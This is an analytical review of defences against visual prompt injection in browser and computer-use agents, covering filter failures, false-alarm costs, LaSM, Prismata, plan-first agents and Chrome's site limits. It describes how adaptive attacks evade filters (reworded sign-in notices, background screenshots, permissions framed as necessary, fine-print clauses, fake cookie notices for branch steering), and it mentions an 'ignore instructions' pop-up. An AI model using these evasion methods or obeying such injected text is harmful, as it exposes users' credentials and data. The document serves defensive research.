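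### Why the filters failed

Most of the filters had already failed against the fixed pages. WARD is the clearest example. It reduced the compromise rate to zero on *VPI-Bench*'s pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly, but barely changed the rate on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages. The attacker didn't need to know anything about WARD and only had to replace an explicit demand with an everyday notice.

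WARD's training may have contributed to this. When Gemini rewrote attacks for it, a second check discarded any that seemed too harmless or merely informative to redirect an agent. That check could easily have discarded an ordinary sign-in notice, because the wording is harmless and the harm comes from the address the button opens.

Embedding-T's failure is less informative because the notice's words were visible only in the screenshot, so a text detector had little or nothing to detect.

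Adapting the attack made the largest difference against SnapGuard. In one case, the filter stopped the attack because the sign-in or permission page scored only 2,349 for visual variety. The attacker put a screenshot of the real website behind the form, and the page passed. In another case, SnapGuard flagged a phrase telling the reader to click, so the attacker reworded it. Neither change affected what the page did. The test set-up also contributed to SnapGuard's low rate on the fixed pages, because plain borders in the browser-use screenshots helped push most of them below the threshold.

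DeAction stopped many clicks on the notification and extension requests, which were unrelated to the user's task. The attacker responded by presenting these permissions as necessary for seeing prices. DeAction was still fairly effective for browser-use agents on pages where the attacker asked for access, with a compromise rate of 43.3 per cent. In-Context Defense made no useful difference for browser-use agents. For computer-use agents, it worked best on sign-in pages, with a compromise rate of 46.7 per cent, because its worked examples show an agent refusing to enter a password.

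Adaptive attacks raised the compromise rate by about five or six percentage points even with Embedding-I, which had raised no alarms on the fixed pages and so gave the attacks nothing to evade. The revised pages were probably more persuasive to the agent itself. This could also explain increases of that size for the other filters, but the increases for SnapGuard, and for DeAction and In-Context Defense on computer-use agents, are much too large to be explained this way.

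### How far the results apply

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on both the agent and the filter:

$$P(\text{compromise}) = P(\text{agent obeys}) \cdot P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{agent obeys}).$$

AdaptiveVPI's high rates required an agent that nearly always obeyed. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom clicked pop-ups in the *ANGLER* tests, so the 92 per cent compromise rate should not be applied to them. The filters' misses are likely to carry over better to other agents, especially for detectors such as WARD, which classify the page regardless of which agent is reading it.

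Pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs also worked on other small models without further changes. On average, they compromised agents running on Gemma-4-12B in 84.1 per cent of browser-use runs and 92.2 per cent of computer-use runs. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, the figures were 94.7 and 83.9 per cent. An attacker could therefore prepare pages on one model and use them against another, though the experiment included no leading commercial model.

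The pages also gave agents little choice but to click the pop-up's button. It was the only button, there was no way to decline, and the website behind the pop-up was a screenshot, so it presumably didn't respond to clicks. Fewer agents might have clicked if the website had worked and the pop-up had included a close button.

The adaptive attacker could query the protected agent and read the filter's explanations, including DeAction's full response. Someone attacking a commercial product could install it and test pages on it, but might learn only whether the attack worked. Still, ten attempts by a small model are a modest effort, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues note that the rates they report are not an upper limit.

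The evaluation also used Qwen3-VL-8B in place of DeAction's original guard model and ended each run at the first blocked action. The results therefore don't show how well DeAction works with a stronger guard, or whether its feedback would have brought the agent back to the task. The measure of compromise slightly favors the attacker because it counts any text typed into the sign-in form, even if it isn't a real password.

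The biggest gap is that none of the tested filters appears to check the concealed address the button leads to. AdaptiveVPI shows that filters fail without the address, but not how well they would do with it.

### The price of catching more

A filter can always catch more attacks by raising more alarms. Each agent made three visits to each of 20 harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner. DeAction blocked the browser-use agent in 43 of 60 runs and the computer-use agent in 5. The detectors raised no alarms on these pages, but most of them hardly ever raised an alarm on the attacks either.

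Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0 per cent for both kinds of agent. To measure false alarms, they replaced each malicious request on the same pop-up pages with a legitimate notice and removed the harmful destination. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Measure | Original WARD, computer-use | Retrained, computer-use | Original WARD, browser-use | Retrained, browser-use |
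|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 91.5 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| False alarms, AdaptiveVPI's harmless pop-ups | 1.1 | 38.9 | 1.1 | 76.7 |
| False alarms, *VPI-Bench*'s harmless pop-ups | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

What these rates would mean in practice depends on how rare attacks are. If an agent meets $k$ harmless pop-ups for every malicious one, the number of false alarms for each attack caught is

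$$\frac{k f}{r}.$$

Suppose that about one pop-up in 1,000 is malicious, so $k$ is roughly 1,000. The retrained detector caught every attack in the test, so $r = 1$. For each attack caught, it would raise about 389 false alarms for a computer-use agent and 767 for a browser-use agent. Fewer than three alarms in 1,000 would be genuine. Reducing this to one false alarm per attack would require a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which is lower than even the original detector's 1.1 per cent.

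The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable count of malicious pop-ups. If they are rarer, the ratio gets worse in proportion. At one in 100,000, the ratio would be about 38,900 for a computer-use agent.

The measured false alarm rates may overstate the rates for pop-ups in general, because the harmless test pages closely resembled the attacks. However, the rates were similar on *VPI-Bench*'s harmless pop-ups, which suggests that this resemblance is not the whole explanation. The retraining may also contribute. WARD's original training included as many harmless examples as malicious ones, but the researchers mention only their attack pages when describing the retraining. A detector retrained on attacks alone could learn that pop-ups in this style are malicious, and adding harmless ones might reduce the false alarms.

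The compromise rate of zero is also uncertain. The paper does not describe testing the retrained detector on attack pages left out of the retraining, or against an attacker who adapts to it. The detector may have learned to recognise these particular pages, and an attacker with ten attempts might get past it too.

### Filters and fine print

None of these studies tests a filter on an instruction inside a privacy policy or terms of service. Cao, Chen and colleagues come closest, because they put some attacks in footer text in both training and testing. But they publish no separate detection rate for footers, and a line added to the bottom of a page is much easier to isolate than one clause in a long document. The instructions they used to train WARD also give disclaimers as an example of additional content that can be harmless. Nearly all disclaimers are harmless, but a fine-print attacker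 relies on the filter treating them that way.

The other filters' designs suggest how they would handle fine print. SnapGuard's first check would probably pass a window full of small type, because dense text makes an image varied. Its second check looks for links and requests for credentials, which also occur in legitimate policies. An image filter may also receive only the part of the policy visible in the window, while a browser-use agent may receive the whole text. PromptArmor is good at finding blunt commands, but an attacker can write an effective clause without one.

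DeAction might work better against the airline attack from the fine-print study. It could detect the attack without finding the clause if it recognised that looking up a flight doesn't require entering personal details on another company's website. But the clause described the visit as an identity check, and DeAction was less strict about typing into a sign-in form than about granting access. The clause's explanation could mislead DeAction as it did the agent.

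## What limits the harm when a filter misses?

A well-written clause that gets past the filter may still not harm the user. The model may decline to follow it, the software around the model may block the harmful action, or the user may refuse permission. Google and Anthropic use all three kinds of protection in their browser agents.

### Training against injected content

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. It puts injected instructions into simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google trains Gemini on known attacks and also uses spotlighting, which directs the model to rank user and developer instructions above anything on the page.

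Claude has become much more resistant to prompt injection since Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025. At that time, attacks succeeded in 23.6 per cent of attempts without extra safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them, according to company figures quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in a test first developed for the pilot succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the separate detection software.

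This suggests that the models themselves have improved. But the test dates from the pilot, so Anthropic has had time to train them against similar attacks. When it released Opus 4.5, the company called a 1 per cent attack success rate a meaningful risk and said no browser agent was immune. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

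Training a model to recognise injected instructions may also do little against a pop-up that contains none, like the sign-in notices in AdaptiveVPI.

### Strengthening selected layers

*LaSM* (2025) alters a trained model without retraining it. Yan, Gui and colleagues presented the method at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

A model passes its input through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between pieces of text and image, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each piece separately. LaSM strengthens both blocks in some layers by a factor $\alpha$. If $X_l$ is the input to layer $l$, the layer computes

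$$X' = X_l + \alpha\,\mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(X_l)), \qquad X_{l+1} = X' + \alpha\,\mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(X')).$$

The researchers multiply the model's stored weights by $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ leaves the layer unchanged. Attention scores come from the product of two sets of weights, so they grow by roughly 21 per cent at $\alpha = 1.1$. This concentrates the model's attention further on whatever already received the most.

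To choose the layers, Yan and colleagues compared cases where the model picked a pop-up's close button with cases where it picked something else. Its attention differed most in layers 21 to 26, but strengthening those layers made the model worse at closing pop-ups. They then started with all 28 layers and narrowed the range from both ends to reach layers 7 to 18. Strengthening those layers raised the share of pop-ups the model chose to close from 8.05 to 84.8 per cent on one set of screenshots. Strengthening only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks lowered the share to under 1 per cent.

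The main test used 200 screenshots, each with twelve styles of pop-up. The pop-up's text either matched the user's request or was unrelated to it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose to close the pop-up.

| Defence | Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated | Qwen2-VL-7B, matched | LLaVA-13B, unrelated | LLaVA-13B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 14.8 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Preference training | 15.9 | 10.5 | 52.3 | 44.9 |
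| Warning to ignore pop-ups | 39.5 | 42.8 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| Prompt to close the page if nothing is useful | 96.3 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 75.2 |
| LaSM | 66.4 | 68.3 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| LaSM with the closing prompt | 100.0 | 99.8 | 86.9 | 90.3 |

The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. It was meant to discourage the two models from interacting with malicious pop-ups, but both closed fewer of them afterwards. Yan and colleagues think DPO pushed the models further towards completing the user's task, which made them more likely to click a button that seemed to help. The result covers only one training method and two fairly small models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's reinforcement learning has the same weakness.

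Yan and colleagues claim a success rate above 95 per cent for every pop-up style. Their table supports this only for Qwen2-VL with both LaSM and the closing prompt. The test also favours any method that makes a model close things, because every screenshot contained a pop-up and closing it was the only correct answer.

LaSM helped less over whole tasks. Yan and colleagues took 224 phone tasks that another model, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, could complete without error, and added a pop-up to one step of each. The model then completed 18.75 per cent of the tasks without a defence and 30.36 per cent with LaSM. With LaSM, its accuracy over all steps fell from 80.02 to 78.70 per cent, a drop they call negligible.

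That average hides a larger loss on ordinary steps, because it includes the pop-up steps, where LaSM helped. There were 911 steps, of which 687 had no pop-up. With LaSM, the model got about 717 steps right, including about 94 in which it closed the pop-up. If both published rates count steps in the same way, its accuracy on the ordinary steps was

$$\frac{717 - 94}{687} \approx 0.91.$$

The model had originally got all 687 ordinary steps right, so LaSM apparently caused an error in about one in eleven. *LaSM* acknowledges in its supplement that the method seems to cause problems elsewhere in the task.

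Yan and colleagues also discuss legitimate pop-ups, such as login windows and save prompts. A malicious pop-up can copy their appearance and timing, so even a person can't reliably tell the two apart by sight, and LaSM isn't designed to. The researchers report that the model still handled input boxes and confirmation dialogs correctly, but they give no separate rate for legitimate pop-ups. They expect a real solution to depend on the model's general understanding.

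### Limiting what outside content can do

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) restricts what an agent can read and click, so that less depends on the agent's judgement. An action such as "click item 101" might buy a bow tie, answer a review or reset a password, depending on the page. Prismata infers what a click would do from the page's code, in which every element sits inside a larger one. The chain of elements from the whole page down to a particular button is called the button's critical path.

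Before each of the agent's actions, Prismata does the following:

1. It captures the page and lists the buttons, links and form fields.
2. For each of these, a language model receives the user's task and the critical path, and decides whether the task calls for using that element. Text elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision, because the model never receives it.
3. A language model labels each part of the page by its source: the site's developer, a user, a seller hosted by the site, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works from the outermost element inwards. If a heading such as "Reviews" shows that users' content is about to begin, everything inside gets that label without the model reading it.
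4. Another model, which receives only the user's task, decides which sources the task requires.
5. Ordinary program code removes content from the other sources, makes the remaining outside content read-only, and rejects any click or typing that exceeds an element's permission.

In step 3, an inner element can never receive more trust than the one around it. Each element $e$ gets the lower of the permissions from steps 2 and 3:

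$$\mathrm{cap}(e) = \min\big(\mathrm{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e),\ \mathrm{cap}_{\text{source}}(e)\big).$$

An attacker therefore has to mislead both checks. This is possible mainly when the agent must go through the attacker's text to reach a useful control and nothing before that text indicates its source.

Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of outside content from 5,664 web pages to find out how common this is. Only 1,086 had a control inside them, and 94 of those had no earlier sign of their source. Those 94 are 0.10 per cent of all outside content, but 8.7 per cent of the content with a control inside. Language models did the labelling, so these counts include their errors.

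The researchers then adapted three pop-ups from the 2024 experiment. One offers a shortcut for the task, one claims the task is complete, and one tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and did tasks from WebArena. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. The table shows percentages of tasks.

| Pop-up | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, Prismata | Task completed, no defence | Task completed, Prismata |
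|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| Shortcut | 63.9 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| Claim of completion | 92.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 24.8 |
| Order to ignore instructions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 |

With Prismata, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. The pop-ups tested were as blunt as the ones that older filters catch, but Prismata depends less on their wording. If it recognises a container as an advertiser's, it can remove a polite sign-in notice with everything else in it, though Villa and Tan did not test such notices.

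In a test on 20 tasks, adaptive versions of the three pop-ups succeeded on 65 to 100 per cent of tasks without Prismata and on none with it. With so few tasks, the latter result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14 per cent.

Prismata reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 3.3 percentage points, or about a ninth. In a 20-task comparison, model charges rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused many earlier labels. The total time of all model requests grew about two and a half times, but the user's wait would grow by less because Prismata sends many requests at once. Prismata also works only for agents that read pages as text, so an agent that receives a screenshot would still see the pop-up.

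### Planning before looking at the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) keep the decision-making model away from the screen. A planner model writes a complete program for the user's task before the agent observes anything. To look up a flight, the program might find the surname box, type the name, enter the confirmation code, submit the form and read out the result.

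While the program runs, another model reads the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as where the surname box is or whether a cookie notice is visible. The program then follows the branch the planner wrote for that case. Text on the screen can affect this information, but it can't add a step to the program.

The planner has to foresee whatever might happen. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of each program was fallback code that a given run never used. The researchers taught the planner to observe the screen, verify its assumption and only then act. With the small model UI-TARS reading the screen and three attempts per task, this raised completed tasks from 11 to 35 out of 60.

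Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 OSWorld tasks that it had completed in one attempt without the restrictions. With the restrictions, it completed 62 of these tasks (57 per cent) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28 per cent) in a single attempt.

The reported 19 per cent improvement for UI-TARS similarly comes from comparing three attempts under the new design with one attempt under the old. With one attempt each, the new design completed 22 per cent of all tasks, compared with 24 per cent for the old one. The new design used 1.88 times as many tokens.

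Villa and Tan argue that this kind of planning can't be transferred directly to the web, because what a click does depends on the page. The experiment's results partly contradict this. With the new design, UI-TARS completed 10 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in up to three attempts, compared with 11 in one attempt without it. But a planner can't handle a task whose steps are written on the page, such as when the user asks the agent to follow a website's installation guide.

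Pop-ups can also exploit this design. Programs for web tasks routinely look for a cookie notice and dismiss it. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement made to look like such a notice could get the agent to click it and take the agent to another site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker influences which of the existing branches the program follows.

A check of the page code caught simple picture advertisements, which carry an "Advertisement" label, but missed advertisements whose code the advertiser had written. The researchers also had an independent model check the screenshot. This checker missed other attacks when its instructions were narrow and interfered with many ordinary tasks when they were broad.

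### Chrome's limits on sites

Google's design for Chrome limits the agent by origin, which is roughly a website's address. For each task, the browser keeps a list of origins whose content the agent may read and a list of those where it may also click and type. A separate function, which sees no untrusted web content, decides which origins are relevant. The model doesn't receive embedded frames from unrelated origins, which include many advertisements.

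In Chrome, the agent needs approval before it goes to a new site, even if the page itself starts the move. A version of the User Alignment Critic, a model that receives only a description of the proposed action, gives this approval. Chrome also restricts model-written addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry private data.

Parker explains that the first version, in December 2025, tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act, with the separate control over reading to come later. Google wanted to see how these limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the limits stop or how many ordinary tasks they interrupt.

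### When the visited site is the attacker

In the airline example, the malicious clause is in the airline's own privacy policy. Neither Villa and Tan nor Foerster and colleagues report testing such a clause, so we can only infer the likely results from their designs.

Prismata is designed for honest sites. It would probably label the clause as the developer's text, and the agent could read it and treat it as true. Prismata's check on clicks might still block a link in the policy, because looking up a flight doesn't require it. But the check covers only actions aimed at an element on the page, so it wouldn't stop the agent from going directly to an address. A site developed by the attacker isn't honest, though Prismata might still block the agent from filling in a credit score box during a flight lookup.

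Chrome would also let the agent read the clause, since the airline's site is relevant to the task. Moving to another site would then need approval from a model that has not read the clause. That is an advantage over DeAction, whose guard sees the same screen as the agent. But airlines use outside companies for payments and identity checks, so the model might approve the move. If the attacker asks for the credit score on the airline's own site, the limit on sites doesn't help.

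Planning in advance gives the strongest protection here. The planner never reads the policy, and a program for looking up a flight would not need to open another company's site or type a credit score. The airline's site could still mislead the model that reads the screen, report a false flight status or misuse the surname and confirmation code. No restriction on the agent can prevent a site from misusing details that the task requires the user to share.

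### Asking the user

Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, and either asks for permission or hands the step to the user. Recognising these actions depends partly on a model, which can miss one. For example, the agent might not check with the user when an unlisted site requests a date of birth.

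In the 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension, Anthropic let users grant or withdraw access to individual websites. Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users could also choose an autonomous mode that skipped these questions, though Anthropic did not recommend it. The attack success rates of 23.6 and 11.2 per cent come from that mode, and Willison called even the lower one catastrophic.

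How much confirmations help depends on the user's answers. In *RedTeamCUA*, attacks on Operator succeeded in 7.6 per cent of cases with its checks in place and in 30.9 per cent when the software approved every request. Suppose that each attack depends on one request and that the user approves a share $q$ of the malicious ones. The success rate is then roughly

$$R(q) = 7.6 + q\,(30.9 - 7.6).$$

Attacks would succeed in about 19 per cent of cases if a user approved half of the malicious requests, and in about 29 per cent if the user approved nine in ten. These figures are rough, partly because the study counted a case as a success if any of its three runs succeeded.

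The realistic value of $q$ is unknown. Parker gives no approval rate for Chrome, and the experiments with Operator's model had no human approving its requests. The closest evidence from people is that 38 of 39 participants accepted the malicious privacy policy, but no agent was asking them for permission.

There is reason to expect a high rate, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. Approving them is nearly always right, so a user can easily get into the habit. A detector that raises hundreds of false alarms for each real attack would make this worse if it passed every alarm to the user. Asking less often would help users pay attention, but the agent would then take more actions unchecked.

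Users can also watch the agent as it works. Chrome lists each step in a work log and lets the user stop the task or take over. But constant watching uses up much of the time the agent is supposed to save, and it may not help much with small print. In Tang and colleagues' study, most people who watched Operator failed to avoid the hidden clause.

### What a confirmation has to show

A user can't detect a concealed destination if the question just repeats the button's label. Asked whether the agent may "continue to sign in", the user sees only the attacker's description of the click. To give the user a real chance, the confirmation would have to show:

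- the address that the click or form leads to, and whether it belongs to the site the user was already on
- the details that the agent is about to send, such as a credit score, and any payment, file or permission involved
- whether the user requested the step or the agent took it from text on the page.

The browser should read the address from the page code instead of relying on the model to supply it. An agent in the 2024 experiment gave the wrong target for its own click, so a confirmation based on its explanation would have repeated the mistake. The browser would also have to check where scripts send data, because the form's address might not have revealed the form-field attack, in which a script sent the data elsewhere.

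One check before the click is not always enough. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack that passes through a harmless intermediate site, so the first address may look fine. The browser would have to ask again if the agent is about to type on an unexpected site. For a download, it has to ask before the first click, because that click can start the transfer.

The confirmation also has to appear in a part of the browser that web pages can't draw on. Otherwise, a page could imitate it or cover the address. Even a correct address helps only a user who knows which company to expect. A user who sees an unfamiliar identity-checking service may not know whether the airline works with it.

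### Should agents discount text that people overlook?

Chen and colleagues attribute fine-print injection to agents giving all text equal weight. This suggests that developers could also counter it by making agents give less weight to small, faint or out-of-the-way text. An agent that ignored text below some level of prominence would never act on a clause in the smallest print of a privacy policy.

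An agent that ignored the text people skip would also miss text that the user needs. Fees, cancellation terms, automatic renewals and safety warnings often appear in the same small print, and some of them are binding whether or not anyone reads them. Reading this text for the user is one of the more useful things an agent could do. Agents already handle it badly, since those in Guo and colleagues' study seldom avoided hidden costs and conditions.

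Discounting small print would not protect against pop-ups, which are usually prominent, and might even make an agent more likely to obey them. In *LaSM*, a model tended to follow a pop-up's instruction when the pop-up was the most noticeable thing on an otherwise nearly blank screen. The effect of prominence varied between models. When the pop-up text was unrelated to the task and there was no defence, Qwen2-VL closed 20.6 per cent of small pop-ups with black text and 14.1 per cent of large ones with red text. LLaVA closed 64.3 per cent of the small ones and 75.4 per cent of the large ones.

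If an agent receives a page as plain text, its software would also have to work out from the style rules how large or faint the words are and pass that on to the agent. An attacker could respond by making the clause a little larger, and most people would probably still skip it, because they ignore privacy policies at any type size.

A more promising approach lets the agent read small print but not take new steps because of it. Prismata already does this with some outside content, letting an agent read reviews but not click anything in them. An agent could then tell the user about a cancellation fee in the terms, but would need permission before following an instruction there to visit another site. The software that carries out the agent's actions has to enforce this restriction, because the model may still treat the visit as part of the user's task after reading the clause.
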